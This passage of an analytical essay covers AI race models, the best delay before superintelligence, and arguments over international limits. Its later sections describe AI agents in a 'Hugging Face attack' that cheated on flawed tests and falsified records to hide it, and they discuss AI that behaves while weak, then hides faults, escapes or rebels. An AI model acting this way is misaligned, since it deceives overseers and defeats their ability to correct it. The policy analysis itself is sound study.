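If both race instead, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an effective hazard, λ (lambda), which is the constant yearly risk that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing risk does. Racing is then worth

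1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good when the number under its fraction is no larger, which happens when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra yearly growth that firms get by racing, so they prefer to pace when the effective hazard is at least that large. For illustration, suppose α − β is 8% a year. If safety research moves at half the speed of full development (g = 0.5), firms prefer to pace once the effective hazard reaches 4% a year. If safety research moves at a tenth of the speed (g = 0.1), the hazard has to reach 7.2%.

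Firms may race even if they would prefer to pace together. A firm that expects its rival to race may race too, because slowing down alone would not slow the rival and would mean giving up growth at the full rate α. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The table shows all three regimes when α is 12% and β is 4%.

| What firms do in equilibrium | Yearly hazard if g = 0.5 | Yearly hazard if g = 0.1 |
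|---|---|---|
| Only racing is an equilibrium | Below 4% | Below 7.2% |
| Racing and pacing both are | 4–6% | 7.2–10.8% |
| Only pacing survives | Above 6% | Above 10.8% |

Hard alignment therefore has two opposing effects. It raises the hazard, which favours pacing, but it also slows safety research, which favours racing because firms would have to give up more growth to stay safe. With a hazard of 5%, the firms in the table could settle on pacing if g were 0.5, but they would race if it were 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress favours pacing, or at least never works against it, even though slow progress makes a race more dangerous by letting the frontier get further ahead of safety each year.

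The incentive to hold back also depends on how far the frontier is already ahead of safety. Suppose the gap is as much as a firm can develop in one year at full speed. Waiting for safety to catch up takes two years if g is 0.5 and ten years if it is 0.1, and existing systems remain dangerous the whole time. If the gap is large enough, firms in the model race forever instead of waiting. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks alignment is hard and current systems are unsafe. It also suggests that firms are more likely to agree to slow down before a large gap opens than afterwards.

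This result depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster comes from pushing the frontier past some unknown point, so the risk disappears as soon as everyone stops. That fits the belief that today's models are safe but the next generation may not be. Neither model allows a firm to withdraw a system it has already built. Real firms can, at least until the system has spread to other people's computers, so waiting may be safer than the September model implies.

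### What hidden progress does to restraint

In the September model as described so far, each firm can see exactly how advanced its rival is. But AI companies often have internal models that are stronger than anything they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider the case where rivals see an AI model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag can build a lead before its rival notices. If the lag is a year and g is 0.5, for example, the lead equals six months of full-speed development.

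Whether the lag ruins an arrangement to pace depends on the risk. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, firms would not pace even without a lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can keep pacing however long the lag is, because a firm that raced would endanger itself too much. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

The longest lag that pacing survives can vary a great deal. This example uses the table's figures for g at 0.5, a discount rate of 10% a year, and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the hazard is 4.2%, barely above the lower cutoff, pacing survives a lag of up to about 21 months. If it is 5%, pacing survives a lag of more than ten years. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms only just prefer restraint. Both firms could then benefit from letting outsiders track their internal progress.

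A firm's incentive to hold back also depends on whether it can see that its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news of a firm's decision to stop reaches its rival too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped if they could see each other clearly. A firm that stopped first would fall behind, and would still face the danger from its rival until the rival learned it had stopped.

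### When greater danger fails to slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that making the catastrophe worse does not deter a race. One player leads by deploying AGI first, and the other follows. The leader gets most or all of the prize if the AGI is aligned, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is misaligned. Because the catastrophe is equally bad for the leader and the follower, its severity does not affect which position a player prefers.

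Suppose deployment costs 1 unit, the AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the winner takes the whole prize. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than about 1.1. But if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each player, deploying brings an average gain only when the prize is worth more than about 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a net loss. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to about 112 while the bottom stays at 1.1. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which players behave self-destructively.

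The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't settle whether high risk can produce restraint, because it only compares deploying first with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system. It leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. This is like considering only the case in Carlsmith's example where the rival rushes, in which the best response is also to rush. Tan acknowledges the difference, saying that the RAND model describes players who have yet to start racing, while the suicide region describes a race already under way.

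The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a race can stop once it has started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that countries can influence what their rivals do. Tan is more pessimistic and predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The months after the Hugging Face attack are a partial test of Tan's prediction. OpenAI paused some of its training and the heads of its main rivals supported a slowdown, which is more restraint than Tan's model implies. But the companies have not agreed on any limit, and because the attack did little damage, it's hard to know how a larger accident would affect the race.

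The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, teams decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and they sacrifice more when they are more hostile to one another. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model also suggests that knowing too much about one another's progress can tempt teams to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, probably mainly because teams in the 2016 model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. When players can respond to one another over time, they can also use information to reward each other's restraint. Both effects might occur in a real race. Tan expects good monitoring to keep a race calm early on but provoke a sprint near the end, when the player behind sees that it is about to lose.

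### Agreements at intermediate risk

In the September model, when risk is in the middle range, both firms would rather hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement can be very effective here because it only has to convince each firm that the other will keep to it. At lower risk, both firms prefer racing and neither would want to sign, while at higher risk they could hold back without a treaty. This suggests that agreements make the most difference at intermediate risk, which fits a moderate view of alignment difficulty better than a very pessimistic one.

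This conclusion has problems at both ends of the risk range. An agreement could still help at low risk. In the low-risk version of Carlsmith's example, both countries would gain a little from one, but either would cheat unless someone strictly enforced it.

At high risk, players hold back without a treaty only if they know the risk is high. Suppose the true hazard is 12% a year but firms believe it is 3%. With the figures in the table, they would race whether g was 0.5 or 0.1. An agreement would do a great deal of good, but the firms would see no reason to make one because they would be acting on the danger they perceive. If hard alignment looks easy until late, as Anthropic warned in 2023 that it might, firms could greatly underestimate the danger.

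### Losses that the players do not count

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's September model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Suppose a disaster would harm society ten times as much as it harms the firms, while only the firms gain from faster growth. With g at 0.5, society would want the firms to pace once the hazard reached roughly 0.4% a year, but the firms would prefer pacing only once it reached 4%. Between those levels, it would be rational for the firms to race even though everyone else would be right to want them to stop.

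But firms also ignore many of the benefits to others. If faster AI development cured diseases, patients might gain far more than the firms earned. If these benefits were also ten times the firms' own, society's threshold would return to about 4%. So the firms' threshold almost certainly differs from society's, but whether it is too high depends on how the ignored harms compare with the value of getting AI's benefits sooner. If the disaster is extinction, the ignored harms are probably much larger.

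The same problem arises between states. Tan calculates that even a player who weighs its own losses carefully deploys earlier than someone choosing for both players would, because both would suffer the catastrophe and the player counts only its own losses. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a government that cared only about Americans would leave out nearly all the deaths in a global catastrophe. Leaving out those deaths may affect a government's decision less than a company's, since the deaths of all its own citizens could already outweigh any prize. It would matter more if the government thought extinction very unlikely, because the decision would then be closer.

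### When players disagree about how hard alignment is

Most of these models assume that the players agree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. This is a serious gap because researchers disagree widely about alignment, and there is no reason to expect governments to agree more.

Suppose, in Carlsmith's example, that one country believes the low-risk figures in the table, the other believes the high-risk ones, and each knows what the other thinks. The optimistic country rushes whatever its rival does. The pessimistic country would prefer that both hold back, but since its rival will rush, it has to choose between 0.35 for rushing and 0.2 for holding back. It therefore rushes too, even though it thinks the race has a 55% chance of killing everyone.

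A player can have this effect without being an optimist, as long as its rival suspects that it might be one. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines two firms that would each stop immediately if they knew the other would, but each thinks the other might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. Endless racing becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. At moderate levels of trust, being able to detect a stop sooner can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

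With more players, it is more likely that at least one thinks alignment is easy enough to race. If each independently has a 10% chance of thinking so, that likelihood is 19% with two players, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Competition adds to the problem even when everyone agrees about the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

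Optimism about one's own safety work can be just as dangerous as optimism about alignment. Tan shows that a player who thinks its safety work is better than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in the chance of success. If a company puts that harm at 100 and thinks its system is five percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's, going first is worth an extra 5 to it. Because this incentive grows with the harm a company expects, two companies that greatly fear misaligned AI could race harder than two that are indifferent to it, if each believes its own safety work is better.

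The most optimistic player can set the pace only if it can reach the frontier, so a small country that thinks alignment is easy will not do so if it can't get enough chips. An optimist may also have reasons to sign a binding agreement. In the low-risk column, the optimistic country prefers both countries holding back (0.728) to both rushing (0.71), and it knows that its pessimistic rival will rush without a deal. It might therefore sign a deal if it were enforced, but would break it otherwise.

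That preference is weak, and the optimist would rather race if waiting reduced the value of the outcome to it by more than about 2.4%. Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains so that losing is less frightening, which could make a deal more attractive. But to make the optimist in this example hold back without enforcement, sharing would have to make a rival's victory worth about 96% as much to it as its own, up from 50%.

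## How much delay is worth having

An agreement to slow AI down is worth signing only if the delay is worth having. To consider that question alone, suppose every country obeys the agreement and they can jointly lift it whenever they choose, although a real agreement may collapse much sooner. How long should they delay superintelligence?

Waiting gives researchers time to make alignment more likely to succeed. But meanwhile, people die from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might ruin civilisation before anyone builds one. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, acknowledges both drawbacks and still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development substantially.

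### When to stop waiting

Let p be the chance that a superintelligence launched now would cause a permanent catastrophe because it was misaligned. Let m be the yearly background risk that a safe superintelligence would remove. For a typical person, m is roughly the chance of dying this year. For humanity as a whole, it is the chance that something other than AI ends civilisation this year. For simplicity, suppose that all that matters is surviving to live alongside a safe superintelligence.

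If p is 20%, launching today has an 80% chance of going well. Suppose a year of research would cut p to 14%, so that a launch next year would have an 86% chance of going well. If m, the chance of not reaching that launch, is 0.75%, then waiting has about an 85% chance of going well overall, so it is better than launching today.

In general, waiting a year gains however much p falls and costs about m(1 − p). The cost includes the factor 1 − p because dying before the launch only loses you something if the launch would have gone well. The stopping rule is therefore:

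Keep waiting while p falls by more than m(1 − p) a year.

Calculus gives the same result. The chance of surviving to time t and then launching safely is e^(−mt) × (1 − p), which rises with t exactly when p falls faster than m(1 − p).

Whether to wait depends on how fast p falls as well as on its level. Suppose m is 0.75%. If the risk is 60% and research lowers it by 0.2 percentage points a year, waiting a year loses 0.3 points and gains only 0.2, so by this rule it is better to launch at once, despite the high risk. If the risk is 6% and falls by two points a year, waiting loses 0.7 points and gains two, so it is better to wait.

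McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total existential risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. This holds if research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year, because a high risk then falls by more percentage points than a low one, but it can fail if research is stuck. The rule also accounts only for near-term progress. If researchers expect a breakthrough in five years, waiting could be right even though the risk from AI is hardly falling yet.

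### Easy, moderate and hard cases

Carlsmith suggests two values for m. The first is 0.75% a year, the share of the world's population that dies annually (about 60 million of 8 billion people). The second is 0.1% a year, for existential risks other than AI. That is about 10% a century, which rounds up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 6%. The table applies both values to three illustrative cases.

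| View of alignment | Risk today | How the risk changes | Best delay for people now alive (m = 0.75%) | Best delay for humanity's survival (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | Halves every year | None | About 3 years |
| Moderate | 20% | Halves every two years | About 6.5 years | About 12 years |
| Hard, with no progress | 90% | Stays at 90% | None | None |

In the easy case, p at first falls by 0.69 points a year, slightly less than the 0.74 points that people now alive lose from each year of waiting. If the goal is humanity's survival, each year of waiting loses only 0.1 points, so waiting is worthwhile until p falls to about 0.14%. But the full three years raise the chance of a good outcome only from 99% to 99.6%. Unless you value future generations enormously, that gain is small compared with the trouble of a treaty.

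An ideal agreement does the most obvious good in the moderate case. For people now alive, the best delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 93%. Most of this gain comes early, with the chance reaching 89% after two years of waiting and 92% after four. An agreement could therefore collapse well before the ideal date and still have been worth making.

In the hard case, waiting gains nothing because p never falls. The conclusion that people should launch despite a 90% chance of catastrophe seems absurd, but it follows from assuming that only reaching a safe superintelligence matters, which makes never building one a total loss. Anyone who values ordinary human life might reasonably prefer never to launch.

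A long delay also makes sense to a pessimist who sees even a small chance that people will use the time to find a different approach. Suppose twenty years of work might produce one with a risk of only 20%. With m at 0.75%, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 2.3%. With m at 0.1%, a chance of 0.3% is enough. If the present approach does improve slowly, so that a 90% risk halves every ten years, the best delay is about 32 years with m at 0.75% and about 60 years with m at 0.1%.

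The rule also gives the risk at which to stop waiting. If the risk halves every H years, that threshold is m/(m + 0.69/H). With m at 0.75%, people should launch at a risk of about 1% if it halves every year, but at 18% if it halves every twenty years. The threshold is higher when progress is slow because each further reduction in risk takes longer. Carlsmith makes a related complaint about some advocates of restraint, who want a formal proof of safety or something close to it before development resumes. Such a fixed standard doesn't account for the harm of waiting longer.

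### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the best delay for people now alive, leaving future generations aside. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, because nearly everyone now alive will die within decades anyway.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with a safe one, death rates would fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means p must be below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit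 falls to 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall by a fixed share each year and asks when to launch. Unlike the stopping rule above, his model counts the years people live before the launch, and some deaths continue after it. If a safe superintelligence ended death altogether, his formula would give the same answers as the rule, and he credits Binder with a similar result from 2021. Some of his best delays are:

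| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

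A long delay is worth having only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real. It is unnecessary when progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and it achieves little when there is almost no progress.

Other assumptions change these figures but not the pattern. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each further year in the future. It drops to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 years if people also value extra years less when they already have many. Launching after 8.4 years still carries a 21% chance that everyone dies.

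Bostrom also favors reaching the finished system quickly and then pausing before wide release, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. In one scenario, that system is five years away. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause before release is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. In both cases, reaching the finished system immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years would be better still.

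*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also finds that a pause can come too early. It models a pause that must keep danger below a ceiling and end before a developer loses its lead. In one example with a twelve-month pause, only starting dates between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both conditions. If the pause starts earlier, researchers learn too little, and some of their knowledge fades before they need it for the final models.

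If nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, Bostrom prefers a policy that adjusts the launch date in response to safety tests to one that fixes the date in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, good test results shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. An agreement with a fixed end date would lose the benefit of adjusting the wait to test results.

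Bostrom does not think his models settle policy, partly because a badly run pause could do harm. But he allows that the United States and China might do well to agree to temporarily suspend large training runs if they are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built.

Bostrom assumes a background death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Carlsmith thinks this is significantly too high. Most people are young and will die decades from now, so far fewer than 2.5% will die in any year soon, and 0.75% is the better figure for a delay of a few years. At 2.5%, the best delay in the moderate case above would be about 3 years instead of 6.5. In Bostrom's own model, the 9.4-year delay would become about 20 years at 0.75%, although the true answer would be somewhat lower because people now alive would be dying faster by then.

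The 97% limit also depends on treating superintelligence mainly as a way to live longer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead treats it as a source of economic growth. In one example, growth accelerates to 30% a year, but because people gain less from each increase in wealth, a benevolent planner would accept at most a 0.0028% risk of extinction. With less risk aversion, the planner would accept far more. Most of the gap between 97% and 0.0028% probably arises because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does.

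### Present and future people

Carlsmith's main reply to Bostrom is that leaving out future generations is "a morally glaring omission". Once they count, the important background risk shifts from individual deaths to the end of civilisation, which is much less likely in any given year. On his figures, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer.

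In the moderate case, extending the delay from 6.5 to 12 years would mean roughly 340 million more deaths that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. It would also lower the risk of catastrophe from about 2.1% to 0.3%, saving an average of about 150 million people now alive. The extension is a mistake if only people now alive matter, but it is probably worth it if human extinction would also prevent a long and good future. Someone who gave equal weight to the survival of people now alive and the survival of humanity would wait about eight years.

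Bostrom himself has argued the other side. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* argued that utilitarians who count all future people should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he does not hold the present-people view all things considered, but thinks it deserves study as one part of a more plausible view. One reader objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Another defended the focus on people now alive by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

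Even people now alive may not want what Bostrom calculates is good for them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that many would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Many also care about their grandchildren, or about humanity continuing after them. Bostrom replies that people care about their ageing parents too, which favours haste, but this does not address the concern for people not yet born. Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Calculating the best date does not secure that consent, so on his view a delay might be justified even after p had stopped falling.

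### If the background risk changes

The world may become more dangerous during a delay. Carlsmith worries that weaker AI systems will help more people make biological weapons before defences catch up, and McAleese adds molecular nanotechnology to the possible threats. If m rose tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, the best delay in the moderate case would fall from about 12 years to just under 6. It takes a large increase in danger to shorten the delay this much, because when p is low, doubling m shortens it by only about as long as p takes to halve, which is two years in this case.

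Rising danger also complicates Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the finished system and pause there. Researchers may learn most at that point, but the world may also be at its most dangerous, with many people already using systems nearly as powerful. Pausing earlier would produce less safety research per month, but the background risk would be lower. Which is better depends on whether the pace of safety research increases more than the background risk does, which nobody knows yet.

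The danger from other sources during a delay could also fall. Carlsmith suggests using existing AI to reduce those risks, and Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine cured ageing without superintelligence. In his scenario where a finished system is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, such a cure would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

It is also far from certain that a safe superintelligence would remove the other risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the view that people can leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith expects that superintelligence could eventually make civilisation much more secure, but would not be surprised if serious dangers continued for years after its creation. The stopping rule counts only the risk that superintelligence would remove. If superintelligence removed half of the 0.1%,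 the best delay in the moderate case would be about 14 years. If it brought new dangers as great as those it ended, such as a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, m would be zero, and waiting would be worthwhile for as long as p kept falling at all.

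## The argument that controllable AI needs no binding international limits

If the risk from misalignment is already small, waiting for it to fall further gains little, and so does a treaty to enforce the wait. Many opponents of international limits go further and think a treaty would do real harm. Their case combines four claims:

1. **Control.** Developers can keep advanced AI under control with ordinary effort.
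2. **Incentives.** Developers have commercial and legal reasons to make that effort.
3. **Remaining harms.** National law, better defences and gradual adaptation can deal with whatever still goes wrong.
4. **Cost.** Binding limits would delay AI's benefits, require intrusive monitoring, protect established companies and lose ground to authoritarian states.

If all four claims are true, binding limits on frontier development have large downsides and prevent very little harm, so they are unjustified. But few opponents of limits rely on all four. Some take no position on whether alignment is easy, and their objections would still apply if it turned out to be hard.

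### What the opponents rely on

The claim that AI is controllable was already common in 2023. Opponents of that year's pause letter argued that AI should be easier to shape than a child or a pet, because engineers can read and change every number inside it, called a weight. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the system's score, adjusts all the weights to improve the score, and repeats this many times. On this view, training would probably remove a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not improve the score.

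The economics blogger Nicholas Decker made a newer version of the case in *AI Alignment is the Default*, written in the summer of 2026 in response to AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When they find that metal fatigue broke an engine, they start inspecting engines for it and move on to the next fault. Decker expects AI to improve in the same way, with AI systems monitoring one another. He fears that AI could destroy or enslave people, but only if other people direct it to. Garriga-Alonso reaches the same conclusion in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* from the behaviour of current models, which he finds "really nice and somewhat naive". He says he is fairly convinced, but not fully.

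Others think control will be easy because AI will never become powerful enough to escape it. *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"; Jones, 2026) describes one future in which AI greatly speeds up economic growth and another in which business continues as usual. Jones describes the second using Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's term for AI, "normal technology". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds AI 2040 implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would make a system nearly all-powerful, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who thinks this is the main disagreement. Buterin would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was a normal technology and lean towards it if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he has no idea which world he is living in.

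Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic whom Zvi quotes, argues mainly from incentives. Customers want products that do what they are told, so he expects companies to keep making progress on alignment without a treaty. He also asks what researchers could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made the models of 2026 safe.

The economist Tyler Cowen shared Tabarrok's comment, but his own arguments are different, and none of them depends on alignment being easy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he argues that much of the economy, including government and the industries it subsidises, will adopt AI slowly. When a friend asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance, Cowen answered, "Not much." The Free Press introduced his March column on the AI arms race by warning that America's enemies won't put brakes on AI even if America does.

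The same is true of much of the opposition from investors. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which they consider essential to American supremacy. Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes at length, mainly objects that AI 2040's controls are authoritarian.

| Critic | Main objection | Does it depend on easy alignment? |
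|---|---|---|
| Decker | Developers can fix faults as they appear | Yes |
| Tabarrok | Companies profit from making AI controllable | Largely |
| Lee | Superintelligence would not be nearly all-powerful | No, but it depends on limited AI |
| Naam | Controls on AI lead to authoritarian rule | Partly, as he would reconsider if he saw evidence of a fast and dangerous takeoff |
| Cowen | Little can slow AI, and rivals would not stop | No |
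| Andreessen and Horowitz | Bad policy hurts start-ups and American technology | No |

Someone who convinced Cowen that alignment was very hard would therefore still have to convince him that a treaty could work.

### Can developers fix faults as they appear?

Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2040, replied to Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagines that Decker falls into Hell, where slow and rather stupid demons enslave him. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. When he asks how they will control the copies, they reply that beatings have worked so far and that they will deal with new problems as they arise. Decker would obviously behave while he was weak and rebel once he was strong, so the demons can infer very little from his good record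 about how the copies will behave.

The story depends on the slave wanting to be free, whereas an aeroplane wants nothing. Alexander thinks AI lies somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and points to the Hugging Face attack. The agents behind it had been through ordinary alignment training, and some falsified their records to hide their cheating. But he concedes that badly designed test questions helped cause the incident, and that cheating learned on such tests does not seem to spread immediately to other situations. So the incident is good evidence that AI can fail in organised and purposeful ways, which engines never do, but much weaker evidence that AI would rebel if it could.

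Aviation has also had failures that people caused deliberately. Airlines had prepared for hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate, and the September 11, 2001 attackers exploited that assumption. More frequent engine inspections do not help against someone who is looking for what the inspectors have missed.

The 2023 argument about training has a similar gap. Training may well remove a hostile plan that doesn't raise the score, but it strengthens undetected cheating that does. Alexander compares this to punishing a child for stealing biscuits, which may teach the child that stealing is wrong or only teach the child not to get caught.

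Some senior people at the leading companies do not think ordinary effort has been enough. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10% and that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

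Decker thinks nobody can align a system that does not yet exist, so the lack of a plan for superintelligence would not surprise him. AI 2040 partly agrees. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Tabarrok that the plan is to quickly build AI as capable as top human experts and pause only then, so researchers would have real systems to study. The disagreement is about whether to stop at that point or keep building and fix faults along the way.

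### Easy problems with no second attempt

Suppose alignment is only as hard as building a steam engine, near the easy end of Olah's graph. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors spent decades improving on it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle and, by some accounts, crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes. Brakes are a simple idea, but steam pumps had never needed them, and it is easy to leave out something that earlier machines didn't need. Engineers survived such mistakes and could correct them in the next machine.

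AI developers may not get that chance. A method could work on every system up to a certain level of capability and then fail on the next one because of a simple fault that developers could fix in a few weeks. If that system can hide the fault and escape, they won't have time to fix it.

Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of aligning each new generation of AI at the first attempt, and can always fix a failure that people survive. Over ten generations, there is a 40% chance of at least one failure. If people can recover from every failure, AI still turns out well. If they could not recover from a failure in the last generation, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and if they could not recover from one in any of the last three, it is 14%. The developer is equally skilled in every case, but engineers normally learn by fixing failures, so ordinary effort is enough only when people can survive them.

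Opponents of limits have a good reply if AI improves gradually, as Garriga-Alonso expects, because developers could then use systems they had already tested to watch each new one. Many opponents of the proposed 2023 pause agreed that sudden jumps were very dangerous, and feared that a pause would cause one. But gradual progress helps only if developers notice small failures and respond to them before moving on. It also does not fully remove the steam engine problem, because at some point people must rely for the first time on a system they could not stop, and nobody has tested the methods under that condition, however easy they turn out to be.

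### How sure must one be?

Someone can believe that ordinary effort will probably be enough and still want limits as insurance. Whether this makes sense depends on what the insurance costs and how well it works. Let q be the chance that ordinary effort ends in catastrophe, f the share of that danger that limits would remove, and c the cost of limits as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe. Limits are worth having when

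q × f > c.

The table shows how confident someone would have to be that ordinary effort will avoid catastrophe before rejecting limits.

| Cost of limits, compared with catastrophe | If limits remove half the danger | If limits remove a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 50% |

At the highest cost in the table, being 85% sure that AI will stay under control is therefore enough to reject an agreement that works badly, but not an effective one. Feasibility matters so much to critics like Cowen because, if almost nothing can slow AI, f is close to zero and limits are a waste however dangerous AI is.

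The downsides of binding limits include any catastrophe the limits could cause. Some opponents fear that a global authority strong enough to stop AI development could become a permanent tyranny. If an agreement added a 2% chance of something as bad as extinction, it would have to prevent more than a 2% chance of extinction to be worth signing. If f is one half, q would have to be above 4%, even before counting the other downsides.

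Opponents also reply that this reasoning would justify banning any new technology, because somebody can always imagine a way for it to end the world, and multiplying even a tiny chance by an enormous loss gives a large expected loss. Tabarrok wants an extremely clear vision of both the risks and the solutions before governments greatly restrict property rights or give power to new institutions. By that standard, not knowing what to do about AI doesn't justify slowing it down.

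Few bans on useful technologies would be justified under the formula. If a technology had a one-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe and a ban would halve that chance, the ban would be worthwhile only if it cost less than a two-millionth of the loss. AI looks different because people who build it, such as Hubinger, put the chance above one in ten. But there are no past cases from which to calculate that chance, so these estimates are judgements, and the opponents are right that a sufficiently alarming judgement could justify almost any rule. The best protection against this is probably to ask for a step-by-step account of how the catastrophe would happen and for evidence on each step, which people can provide for AI much better than for most imagined disasters.

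People should also give AI risk less priority when they come to think it is less likely. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he said so, people told him to keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The post accepts that 1% of a huge loss is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority becomes perhaps a hundred times less important. In the table's terms, someone who puts q at 1% can still support a cheap and effective agreement, but should reject one that costs more than half a percent of the loss from catastrophe.

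Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that their investment advice to him has been mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some of it paid off well. Such advice is consistent with worrying about AI, because if AI will either make investors rich or kill them, they gain nothing by betting on the second outcome. High share prices are therefore poor evidence that AI is safe.

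### Whether companies have enough reason to be careful

Companies have a strong reason to fix faults that customers can see, because a chatbot that insults customers or deletes their files will lose business. They have less reason to pay for protection against faults that appear only when a system is much more powerful or detects no sign of monitoring, because a system that only seems aligned sells just as well, at least until it fails.

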